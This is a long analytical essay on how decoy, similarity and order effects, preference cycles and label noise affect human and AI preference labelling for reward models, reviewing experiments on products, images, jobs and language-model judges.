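Most of the early experiments described products with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the decoy effect may be confined to such descriptions, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. The effect typically failed to appear when people experienced the product, for example by tasting a drink. It also failed when just one attribute was shown as a picture, as when hotel rooms were presented with a price and a photograph. They proposed that people can make the necessary comparisons between numbers but not between perceived qualities, and they questioned whether the effect has any practical significance. Yang and Lynn (2014) also reported difficulty producing the effect with pictures and verbal descriptions. Sometimes the decoy even helped the competitor, which researchers now call a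 repulsion effect.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect has boundary conditions, which Rath and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*. People must not already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor, because then a decoy can change few choices. They must easily see that the target dominates the decoy, and must not strongly like or dislike the decoy. Differences between people in how they weight the attributes can also obscure the effect. On this account, the failed experiments violated at least one of these conditions.

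Simonson similarly thought that the principle still applies in the marketplace, with caveats, as Louise Lee (2014) reported for Stanford's business school. Trueblood and colleagues also cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, a 1999 study that found context effects in real in-store purchases.

The reply is plausible, but it could be used to explain away any null result after the fact. A better test checks the conditions first. Trendl and colleagues did this in 2021 with films as the options. According to Rath and colleagues, that study met all the listed conditions and found an effect of precisely zero. Later replications fit a middle position. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* describes the decoy effect as frequent with numerical attributes, typically weaker with pictures and sometimes reversed. Both sides' accounts would predict a weak decoy effect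 among long texts, which lack numerical attributes and rarely dominate one another at a glance.

### Magnitudes and kinds

Numerals cannot fully explain decoy effects, because animals show them too. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) instead proposes a distinction between visual attributes that people perceive as magnitudes, such as the volume of a bottle, and those with no natural scale, such as colour. If the decoy works by making the target's size look larger or more attractive by contrast, it should work mainly with magnitudes.

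In the first of four experiments, 1,493 online participants chose between photographs of a large, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. The decoy matched one of the bottles in size and price but was only partly full. The large bottle's share rose from 42.5% to 69.9% when its decoy was added, and the small bottle's rose from 57.5% to 80.1% with its own. The effects were in the same direction in the other three experiments, which used seats at a debate, pool tables in a game of chance, and photo prints.

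The effect reversed when the attributes were qualitative. In one experiment, 2,005 people chose between company logos in two typefaces. The decoy shared the target's typeface but had uneven letter spacing. It lowered the target's share from 55% to 46%, although only 1.5% of those who saw the decoy chose it. A badly drawn arrow sign lowered the share of a similar, well-drawn sign from 40.3% to 31.5%, and only 0.2% chose the bad one.

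The table shows the decoy results so far in log-odds. Three experiments compared one decoy with the other instead of with no decoy. This counts the effect twice, so their log-odds are halved.

| Options | Participants | Target's share | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products with two numbers, averaged | 153 | +9.2 points | about +0.37 |
| The same products, two weeks apart | 93 | 53% to 56% | +0.20 |
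| Rectangles | 53 | 51% against 46% | +0.10 |
| Olive oil bottles | 1,493 | +27.4 and +22.6 points | +1.1 |
| Photo prints | 237 | 28.4% to 56.9% between decoys | +0.60 |
| Seats | 200 | 39.8% to 58.4% between decoys | +0.38 |
| Pool tables | 1,604 | 31.5% to 42.4% between decoys | +0.24 |
| Scarf fabrics | 1,496 | 64.8% to 55.2% | −0.40 |
| Logos | 2,005 | 55.0% to 46.0% | −0.36 |
| Arrow signs | 2,504 | 40.3% to 31.5% | −0.38 |

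"Small" is therefore a poor general description of decoy effects. A shift of 0.4 is enough to cancel a 60–40 preference, and adding a decoy changed which option was more popular for both the oil bottles and the logos. But the sign of the effect depends on the material, so a developer cannot simply add a figure from consumer research to a model of labelling.

Brendl and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may see the target and the decoy as examples of one category and judge them as more alike than they are. This could explain the reversals by lowering people's opinion of the target and raising their opinion of the decoy. The reversals differ from the similarity effect, in which the added option takes votes for itself, because almost no one chose the added option with the logos and the signs.

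### Who dominates the decoy

Rath and colleagues think that many failed experiments had a flaw that was not covered by the original list of conditions. A decoy is supposed to be worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. Experimenters usually check this one attribute at a time, but people may judge options as wholes. Suppose that the competitor is a rectangle 5 units wide and 10 high, the target is 10 wide and 5 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The competitor does not dominate the decoy attribute by attribute, because the decoy is wider. But anyone who judges by area will find the decoy worse than both, since its area is 40 and theirs are 50.

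They illustrate the consequence with a tally in which each option earns a point for every pairwise comparison it wins, and the option with the most points is chosen. The target and the competitor tie with each other. If only the target beats the decoy, the target leads by one point to zero. If both beat the decoy, they have one point each and remain tied.

To test this, they designed star-like shapes for which the target beat the decoy much more reliably than the competitor did. The stars produced a positive decoy effect even when the three shapes formed a triangle on the screen, a layout in which Spektor and colleagues had earlier found the effect reversed. Rectangles, which had a weaker asymmetry, produced no overall effect in that layout.

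This account matters for labelling because labellers usually give one overall verdict. A response with an obvious error will tend to lose to both good responses, however it compares with them in length or tone, and a response that loses to both is not a decoy.

### Order and layout

Evans, Holmes and colleagues, in *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, showed 50 students rectangles one at a time, for a second each. When students chose either the target or the competitor, they chose the target 62% of the time if the order was competitor, decoy, target, but only 40% of the time if it was target, decoy, competitor. The average over all six orders was 51%.

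Their second experiment suggests a simpler explanation than a decoy effect that reverses with order. For another 50 students, they used a decoy that was equally inferior to both other rectangles, so "target" was only a label carried over from the first experiment. The same two orders gave 64% and 39%, so most of the swing must come from order and not from dominance. In their model, this order effect comes from forgetting, which changes how people compare an early option with later ones.

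They also reanalysed an older experiment that showed all three rectangles on screen together. The target's share was 59% or 66% when it was in the middle, and 43% or 37% when the competitor was. The competitor gained almost as much from the middle position as the target did, so much of the pattern could be a preference for that position, although closeness to the decoy may contribute. Across all arrangements, the target's share was 53%. As with the position bias discussed earlier, random ordering would average out most of the swing, leaving the target with that 53% share.

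Layout mattered less when people chose between oil bottles. The decoy effect persisted when Brendl and colleagues moved the decoy to the side, and when they stacked the bottles vertically with the competitor between the target and its decoy. Reversals that depend on position may be more common when people judge sizes than when they choose what they want.

### Reversals among paid jobs

In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood tested whether stable preferences protect people from context effects. Online workers chose between counting jobs, one with more screens and fewer objects on each, and the other with fewer screens and more objects on each. In some blocks, the workers then had to do the job they had chosen. Of the 199 who finished the first experiment, the analysis kept 159 who had counted accurately.

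Experience did change the workers' preferences. Those who began by choosing without doing the jobs picked the longer, easier one 51% of the time, and this fell to 34% once they had to do the job they chose.

The context effects still appeared, but in the opposite direction. In the first block, before these workers had done any job they chose, the longer job received 21% of choices when an extreme option made it the middle one, and 47% when it was at one end. The shorter job received 23% in the middle and 41% at one end. Decoys also slightly reduced choices of their targets. The longer job received 45% when it was the target and 48% when it was not, and the shorter job received 44% and 49%. Since the reversals were there from the start, learning from experience did not cause them.

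Liu and Trueblood show in simulations that unequal attribute weights can reproduce the choices, and that reversals can arise from several processes, including noise in how people represent the options. The compromise result could also simply reflect mixed tastes. Workers who want as few screens as possible choose one extreme, those who want as few objects as possible choose the other, and the middle option loses workers who would otherwise have chosen it. Something similar could happen with answers of three lengths if some labellers want brevity and others want detail. Adding an extreme answer would then lower the middle answer's share of choices rather than raise it.

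### From products to chatbot responses

Most qualities that labellers judge in a response, such as tone, clarity and the choice of approach, have no obvious scale, so they are closer to a typeface than to the volume of a bottle. Correctness can be a matter of degree, but a labeller has to work it out. If the distinction drawn by Brendl and colleagues carries over from images to text, a flawed response would more often hurt a good response of the same kind than help it. For instance, a labeller who finds an invented citation in one answer may distrust another answer with the same structure. That would be the opposite of the hypothetical example in the previous section, where slightly worse long answers made other long answers look better.

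Length is the main exception, because labellers see it immediately and perceive it as a magnitude. In 1982, Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less with more options or attributes, because people would find it harder to recognise. They thought the range of values on an attribute might matter more in complex choices, because people can pick it up from a quick scan. A very long response could therefore make a fairly long one seem moderate even if labellers don't notice which response dominates which. A labelling tool that displayed numerical scores for helpfulness or accuracy beside each response would be even closer to the conditions of the early experiments.

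People often fail to see dominance even in simple images. In the scarf experiment, 1,449 participants passed the attention check and later chose directly between the target and the decoy. Of these, 677 (47%) preferred the decoy or could not decide, and Brendl and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. A labeller comparing two responses has to read several paragraphs, and one response will often be better on some points and worse on others.

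The condition about prior preferences has the opposite implication. Developers often collect comparisons between samples from the same model, and many of these samples are close in quality. Context effects can most easily change choices between such samples, though their true scores also differ least.

The evidence does not support correcting for decoys by a fixed amount or assuming that they have no effect. A decoy may help a response in one choice set and hurt it in the next. If the direction of the effect is unrelated to any feature of the responses, the learned reward will hardly change. A consistent bias is most likely for length, or for a kind of answer that the language model often produces in flawed versions.

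### Close substitutes without dominance

The similarity effect needs only two responses that appeal to the same people for the same reasons. People do not have to see that one option is worse than another or perceive an attribute as a magnitude.

There are fewer experiments on the similarity effect than on decoys, but their results are fairly consistent. In Amos Tversky's 1972 experiments, all 8 participants who chose among gambles showed the effect, as did 6 of the 8 who chose among scholarship candidates. Only 3 of 8 did so with visual patterns, by the count of Trueblood and colleagues. Similarity was also the largest of the three effects in their rectangle experiments and in the 2012 inference task. However, Liu and Trueblood cite work in which changes to the display reversed all three effects.

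The size of the shift depends on how close the substitutes are. For two interchangeable responses, it is ln 2, or 0.69, as in the earlier three-response example. The inference task came fairly close, with a shift of 0.53 (51% against 30%). The shift with the rectangles was only 0.15, probably because two rectangles of similar shape are far from interchangeable to someone judging their areas. With three interchangeable responses in a set of four, the shift would be ln 3, or 1.10, as large as the decoy effect with the oil bottles.

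Even if labellers can find a small difference between near-copies and all choose the better one, the reward model must also distinguish the copies. Only then does the better copy keep its full share, with its odds against the third response unchanged. Suppose 60% of labellers choose the better of two near-copies, none choose the worse one, and 40% choose the third response. If the network gives both copies the same score, the multinomial logit fits best when it predicts a 30% share for each. The third response again scores ln(4/3) higher than each copy, as it would if the labellers had split their votes at random.

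Similarity effects are therefore the better-supported concern when labellers choose among three or more responses. A developer can also estimate this risk in advance by counting near-copies in the choice sets, but would need to know how labellers perceive each response to find effective decoys.

### Language models as choosers

Language models now label much preference data, so their context effects also matter. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted the classic decoy experiment to prompts. The models chose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating, and the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options.

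A decoy made GPT-4 choose the more expensive target 38 percentage points more often, but the cheaper target only 5 points more often, which was not significant. A decoy effect like the one people showed with the oil bottles should have helped both. An earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, showed almost no decoy effect in the same format, with changes of 0 and 3 points.

Other models were just as uneven. With a decoy, Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, chose the cheaper target 20 percentage points more often but the more expensive one 18 points less often. It had chosen the expensive option almost every time without a decoy, so that share had little room to rise. The original GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, and Itzhak and colleagues attribute its negative scores to this. Mistral's instruction-tuned model showed a 24-point effect for the expensive target,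 compared with 3 points for the version without that tuning.

These models are all long out of date, and people show the decoy effect most readily when each product is described by two numbers, as it was here. The results therefore don't provide an estimate of the effect in a current model that compares whole responses. They suggest that developers should measure the effect for each labelling model, because its size and sign differed between models of the same period.

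The similarity problem does not depend on human psychology either. Even without a mixed population of tastes, a single language model's choices can vary between prompts that the reward model does not distinguish. If the language model prefers one kind of answer on 60% of such prompts and another kind on 40%, and each choice set contains two near-copies of the first kind and one answer of the second, the second kind again gets a fitted score that is higher by ln(4/3).

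## What pairwise labelling removes and what it leaves

The experiments in the previous section all gave people or language models at least three options. A labeller who sees only two responses has no third option to influence the choice, so the argument from pairs is correct about context effects within a single comparison. But it does not show that every pair in a preference data set was labelled this way, or that one score per response can explain a labeller's choices across different pairs.

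### How developers collect comparisons now

A training file can consist entirely of pairs even though nobody compared two responses in isolation. This was common in early work. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and GPT-4 scored four responses per prompt for the UltraFeedback data set. Developers then converted these rankings and scores into pairs.

Some recent data sets do come from screens that show two responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants read a question with two answers side by side and marked their preference on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA data set used in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), also records the direction and strength of preferences from several annotators.

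Labelling practice varies more for image generators. According to *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), HPSv2 and Pick-a-Pic contain pairwise choices, while ImageReward contains rankings of four to nine images. For the paper's own data, professional designers saw two images at a time, but all six pairs for a prompt came from the same four images. Zhu and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each designer's six choices to rank the images.

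Describing a data set as "pairwise" and "human" can mislead readers about how the preferences were collected. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human pairwise preferences between long answers. Based on the stated sizes of its sources, at most about 53,000 of these, or 4%, can come from people who compared two answers directly. The rest come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, with one comment counted as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. Voters could see the whole thread, so a weak comment could affect how they saw a better one. They could also vote for several comments, so near-copies need not split the vote as they do when each voter can pick only one.

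AI judges sometimes read a whole list of responses at once. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to favour earlier responses. When it produced a ranking directly, the correlation between position and verdict was 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the data set.

The premise that labelling uses pairs therefore holds for some recent human labelling of chatbot answers, but a developer has to check it for each data set.

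### Criteria that change between pairs

Preferences can form a cycle, as noted earlier, when different attributes decide different pairs. *ELSPR* (2025) describes how this can happen to an AI judge. Suppose that the judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and that the answers have these ranks, with 1 the best:

| | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
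| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on tone and brevity. The judge produces this cycle even though it applies the same rule every time and makes no mistakes.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four data sets of such cycles, each with 216 to 363 examples, from UltraFeedback, which rates answers on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers looked for groups of answers whose ratings would form a cycle if a different criterion decided each pair, and labelled the pairs that way. The data sets show that real answers have the mix of strengths needed for a cycle, but not how often labellers switch criteria, because the researchers made the switches themselves.

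*ELSPR* also suggests that a judge may not notice small differences. This can produce a bias that depends on a feature of the answers, such as length. For example, suppose three answers have 100, 200 and 300 words, and each is slightly less accurate than the one before. A labeller who overlooks the small losses of accuracy picks the longer answer, preferring 200 words to 100 and 300 words to 200. But the labeller notices the larger loss between the 100-word and 300-word answers, and picks the 100-word answer because it is more accurate.

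If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the cycle cancels out and the fitted scores are equal. But if developers mostly compare answers of similar length, the reward model will score longer answers higher. Best-of-N selection will then pick the 300-word answer, although the same labeller would have chosen the 100-word answer over it. This bias arises even though labellers saw only two responses at a time.

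Vague instructions make annotators more likely to switch criteria between items. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes measuring an annotator's consistency by the absence of cycles, but warns that this works less well for broad criteria such as overall quality, because annotators may judge different items by different aspects. Preference labelling often calls for this kind of overall judgement.

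Some evidence suggests that switching criteria affects AI judges. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked judges to compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing them every pair in both orders. They attribute part of the inconsistency to "situational preference", meaning that a judge lacks one stable standard for a question. When the judges first wrote their own rubric, contradictions between the two orders fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. If the rubrics kept the criteria constant, most of the inconsistency had other causes. Close calls are a likely cause, since inconsistency was about 200% higher on answers of similar quality.

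### Memory of earlier pairs

People may also remember a response from one pair when they judge the next. In the interface that Zhu and colleagues used, the same four images return in successive pairs. If the order is random, there is a three in four chance that a designer has already seen any given third image before comparing A with B. A flawed version of A seen a minute earlier could act as a decoy, or it could make A's whole style look worse, as the badly spaced logo did in the experiments described earlier.

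This risk is smaller when each response appears in only one comparison and the next pair answers a different prompt, because the labeller then rarely has a close decoy to remember. A standard may still carry over from earlier pairs, so that a 400-word answer looks brief after two answers of 1,000 words. If the prompts come in random order, such shifts should be mostly unrelated to the features of the two responses being compared, so they should largely average out. Remembered decoys remain a risk when a tool shows a labeller several answers to the same prompt in a row.

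If a developer sends an AI judge each pair in a fresh prompt, the judge's input contains nothing from the earlier pairs, so carry-over cannot explain any cycles in its choices.

### Labellers who disagree

Pooling labels from different people can also create cycles. Suppose three labellers rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is known as a Condorcet cycle.

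In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. They also prove that with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

The simplest case helps explain why. If three labellers rank three responses at random, the majority forms a cycle 5.6% of the time. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, which already gives a 44% chance of at least one cycle. With 300 responses, the chance is over 99%. But on average, only 5.6% of triples form a cycle, however many responses there are. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect fit is almost impossible, which is much weaker than showing that the learned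 reward has a large error. The theorem also assumes that every ranking is possible. When all labellers agree that some responses are worse than others, cycles can occur only among the responses they disagree about.

### How many cycles noise produces

Counting cycles is the most common test of whether pairwise data fit a single set of scores. The count means little by itself because noise also produces cycles. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the choice rates are 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 69% for A over C. If a labeller compares each pair once, the probability of the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31, or 11%. The probability of the opposite cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, also 11%. The labeller therefore has a 22% chance of producing a cycle, even though one score per response fits the choice rates exactly.

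The noise baseline depends on the size of the score gaps, the number of responses, whether ties count, and whether the votes come from one labeller or a majority. The table gives some examples. The rate for five rankings comes from Zhu and colleagues, and the rates for coin flips on three responses and for broken transitivity with ties come from Amidei's counts of possible outcomes. The others follow from the same kind of counting.

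| What is counted | Rate from noise alone |
|---|---|
| Cycles among three responses, coin-flip choices | 25% |
| The same, Bradley–Terry choices with neighbouring gaps of 0.405 | 22% |
| The same, with neighbouring gaps of 1 | 13% |
| The same, with neighbouring gaps of 2 | 3% |
| At least one cycle among four responses, coin-flip choices | 63% |
| Strict cycles among three responses, random wins, losses and ties | 7% |
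| Any break of transitivity among three responses, including ties | 52% |
| Majority cycle, three random rankings of three responses | 6% |
| At least one majority cycle, five random rankings of four responses | 21% |

A difference in definitions can therefore look like a difference in behaviour. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a violation when a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. By that definition, a judge answering at random would fail 52% of the time, seven times as often as it would produce a strict cycle. Amidei suggests that the rate expected from random answers may also explain a 2017 finding by Hui and Berberich that preferences were transitive when annotators had to choose one option, but not when they could declare a tie. Random answers are transitive 75% of the time without ties and 48% of the time with them.

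The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two directions are equally likely, whatever the scores. A developer could sort the responses in each triple by length and count the cycles in each direction. The cycles from the example labeller who overlooks small losses of accuracy would all run the same way. Random flips can also cause a modest imbalance, so that alone would not prove there was such a labeller. With score gaps of 1 between neighbouring responses and a flip rate of 0.2, one direction is 1.16 times as likely as the other.

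### Cycle rates of AI judges

Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, and take the higher rates as signs of inconsistency, but they give no noise baseline. A chooser that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would produce these rates if it preferred the better of two neighbouring responses 84%, 74% and 70% of the time, respectively.

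The rates may also include position bias. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A. If they presented the answers in each pair in that order, a judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle every time. The two judges with the higher rates were also more sensitive to position in another of their tests. Swapping the answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and Llama's by 1.7, but raised GPT-4o's by 0.5. In the same illustration, a triple is untestable if B beats both A and C. Leaving out such triples raises the coin-flip baseline from 25% to 33%.

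Counting documents instead of triples can make cycles look more common. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four AI judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents and found at least one cycle in 33 to 50% of the documents. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if only 1% of triples were cyclic, spread at random, 43% of documents would still contain at least one cycle.

On the worst document, however, one judge, Mistral Small 3.1, produced cycles in 17 of its 56 triples (30.4%). Eight summaries can form at most 20 cycles, and random verdicts would produce 14 on average, so the judge was no more consistent on this document than chance. It may have found the summaries nearly equal, so the cycles don't necessarily show that it applied conflicting criteria. Removing the cycles did little to improve the rankings. A method that looks for the ranking that reverses the fewest verdicts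 agreed with human coherence scores better than simple win rates did for only one of the four judges.

### A test based on choice rates

Repeated choices allow a stronger test, because researchers can estimate each choice rate and compare the violations with the amount expected from sampling error. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this test to seven open-weight language models. In four separate tasks, the models picked the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly under four prompt wordings and in both orders.

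The test measures departures from strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues order the items by average win rate. For each triple A, B, C in that order, the shortfall is the amount by which the choice rate of A over C falls below the larger of the rates for A over B and B over C. For example, if the rates are 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 55% for A over C, the shortfall is 5 points. They average the shortfall over all triples, counting zero where there is no violation.

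To find out how much of the average shortfall is noise, they fitted a curve that predicts each choice rate from the difference between the two items' win rates. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from it, with the same number of choices per pair as in the real data, and calculated the average shortfall in each. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. This was still true when they analysed each prompt wording and order separately.

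The median excess across prompts and orders ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 9.2 points (OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas). For jokes, probably the closest of the four tasks to judging chatbot answers, it ranged from 1.1 to 5.8 points. These are averages, so some triples had much larger violations. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

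The way Chawla and colleagues assigned letters to the items weakens the conclusion that no single ordering with independent noise can explain the choices. They used random letters to avoid favouring any item, but according to their published algorithm, they drew the letters once for each pair and kept them through all prompts, orders and repetitions. If a model picks some letters more readily than others, each pair's choice rate shifts by its own fixed amount. Such shifts cause violations that neither more samples nor the controls for prompt and order can remove. Chawla and colleagues mention a separate check for label effects but concentrate on prompt and order. Their baseline curve also only approximates a model with one score per item, and is accurate when the scores are close together.

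A second analysis helps separate these explanations. Chawla and colleagues propose that each model's choices come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. They fitted such a mixture to four-fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the choices on the rest. Random letter effects on the fitted pairs could not improve these predictions, because the held-out pairs had their own letters. The mixture still predicted better than a single ranking, most clearly on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The improvement was small or absent on jokes and cities. Some violations therefore reflect the items themselves, but the evidence is weakest for jokes, the task most like judging the quality of text.

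Violations on questions about half-lives cannot reflect conflicting values, because those questions have correct answers. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". On the city task, for example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its fitted rankings and forty-first in the dominant one. An AI labeller that is confused in this way about a kind of answer introduces systematic bias.

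### Human labellers

There is less evidence on people. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human votes on the moral dilemmas. About 59% of the comparisons matched a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, 26% matched one that protects doctors and executives at their expense, and 15% matched a third. This describes a divided population in which each voter may be entirely consistent. Chawla and colleagues report the transitivity test only for the language models.

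Zhu and colleagues counted the prompts on which the majority preferences of five designers formed a cycle. The rate ranged from 6.2% to 15.0% across nine criteria such as typography and colour harmony, compared with 21.1% for random rankings. Four of the nine rates were significantly below the random rate. For groups of five in other datasets, the rate was 6.0% for photo-style images from HPSv2, 10.7% for sushi rankings and 14.6% for film ratings.

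They conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking with individual noise, and that the low cycle rates rule out opposing camps. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second does not follow. If four designers agreed on every prompt and the fifth always ranked the images in reverse, the majority preferences would never form a cycle. The average rank correlation between designers would be +0.2, close to the highest value that Zhu and colleagues found. A low rate of majority cycles shows that a single ranking can represent the majority, but it is little evidence that everyone shares that ranking.

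Zhu and colleagues also observed no cycles within any one designer's choices. The data contain 3,600 sets of six comparisons. If designers slipped in 1% of comparisons, we would expect cycles in about 100 sets, and people probably slip more often than that. The designers continued choosing "until their ranking was settled", so the interface or the later conversion to rankings may have removed any cycles. Amidei describes a labelling tool that would also prevent cycles. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, the tool records a preference for A over C without asking. The preferences inferred from Reddit scores cannot contain cycles either, because each comment has a single score and a single date.

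Feng and colleagues come closer to testing individual labellers of chatbot answers. On complex tasks, their human judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 33.2% of pairs when the order of the two answers changed, and an average of 6.5 verdicts per question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If the human judges compared six answers in both orders, as the AI judges did, they gave 30 verdicts on 15 pairs per question. About five of those pairs were contradictory, and each needs at least one change, which leaves only about 1.5 of the 6.5 changes for conflicts between pairs. Most of the measured inconsistency would then come from people contradicting themselves on the same pair. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because these experts took an average of 10.4 minutes per comparison on the harder questions in a related timing study.

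Some developers remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checks its labels against a reward model that follows human judgements, and corrects or gives less weight to those that create cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) also treats cycles in AI feedback as mostly random errors, but acknowledges that its filter may discard valid preferences when answers have different strengths. Filtering loses little when cycles come from near-ties, but when they come from a change of criteria, as in the example with answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, it may delete the one comparison in which the labeller noticed the loss of accuracy. The remaining data would then fit the Bradley–Terry model better but favour length more strongly.

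## How much label noise there is and what it does to a reward model

Testing the claim that context effects are small next to label noise requires measuring the noise. Researchers usually quote how often labellers agree with one another, but this overstates the noise, since two labellers may disagree because they want different things from a response. More careful labelling would not change that. Noise in the strict sense comes from labellers who would choose differently on another day and from recorded labels that do not match the labeller's choice.

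### Agreement and repeat consistency

To turn an agreement rate into an error rate, suppose that one response in each pair is better, and that two labellers each pick the worse one with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Rearranging gives (1 − 2e)² = 2 × agreement − 1. At 68% agreement, e is 0.20, the flip rate that requires 2.8 times as many labels. The same formula applies when one person judges a pair twice.

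Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on personal memories. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated it "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better", but that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Some of the remaining 32% may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, so the rate of outright reversals could be lower.

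*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger data set, gives a very different figure. It contains 20,832 votes, mostly from researchers, on pairs of answers to scientific questions. A second expert voted on each of 400 examples, and experts also voted again on their own examples after at least two weeks. Experts agreed with themselves 94% of the time and with each other 82% of the time.

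Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite higher agreement rates from other projects, 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions.

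| Who judged the same pair | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same expert, two weeks apart or more (Zhao and colleagues) | 94% | 3% |
| The same user, three days apart (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% | 20% |
| Different people, answers of clearly different quality (Feng and colleagues) | 85.5% | 8% |
| Two experts (Zhao and colleagues) | 82% | 10% |
| Different people, answers of similar quality (Feng and colleagues) | 66.8% | 21% |
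| Researchers and annotators, HH-RLHF | 63% | 24% |
| Online participants and HH-RLHF labels (Wu) | 56.1% | 33% |

Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators, so their inconsistency rates measure disagreement between people and do not show that any annotator contradicted themselves.

The choice of pairs probably explains much of the gap between 94% and 68%. The experts mostly compared answers from different language models, some much stronger than others, while the ChatGPT users compared two answers from the same model. The error rates in the last column are also rough, because the experts could vote for a tie or for "both bad", which the formula doesn't account for. Different kinds of noise can also produce the same rate. People would agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had an 80% chance of picking the same answer each time they saw a pair, but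 also if they were certain about 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. In the second case, the noise would hardly affect the pairs that matter most.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

The SciArena figures let us estimate roughly how much of the disagreement between experts comes from inconsistency and how much from stable differences in preference. An expert agrees with themselves 94% of the time, so two experts with the same preferences should agree with each other about as often. They agree only 82% of the time, which would require them to hold different preferences on about 14% of pairs. On this estimate, stable differences account for roughly two-thirds of the disagreement.

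Wu puts the baseline noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%. Errors at that rate would lower agreement only to 75–82%, so differences in taste or instructions would have to explain the rest of the drop to 63%. The online participants were told only to pick the better response, whereas the original annotators judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness.

Near-ties also lower agreement, even when annotators rarely prefer opposite options. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, only one declared a tie. If they had been required to choose and had settled ties by tossing a coin, they would have agreed at most 67% of the time, which is within the range of the figures for HH-RLHF and general instructions.

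Other disagreement follows features of the responses, such as length and citations. Zhao and colleagues added these features to a Bradley–Terry fit and compared the results with those from other public arenas. One unit of the scaled difference in length added 0.14 to the log-odds in SciArena, 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena, whose users compare answers that cite web sources. The citation weights are harder to justify than the length weights. In Search Arena, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. The SciArena experts rewarded supporting citations (0.155) and penalised irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). An irrelevant citation does not make an answer better, so the weight of 0.27 looks like systematic bias, and it is larger than the shift of 0.20 in the worked examples.

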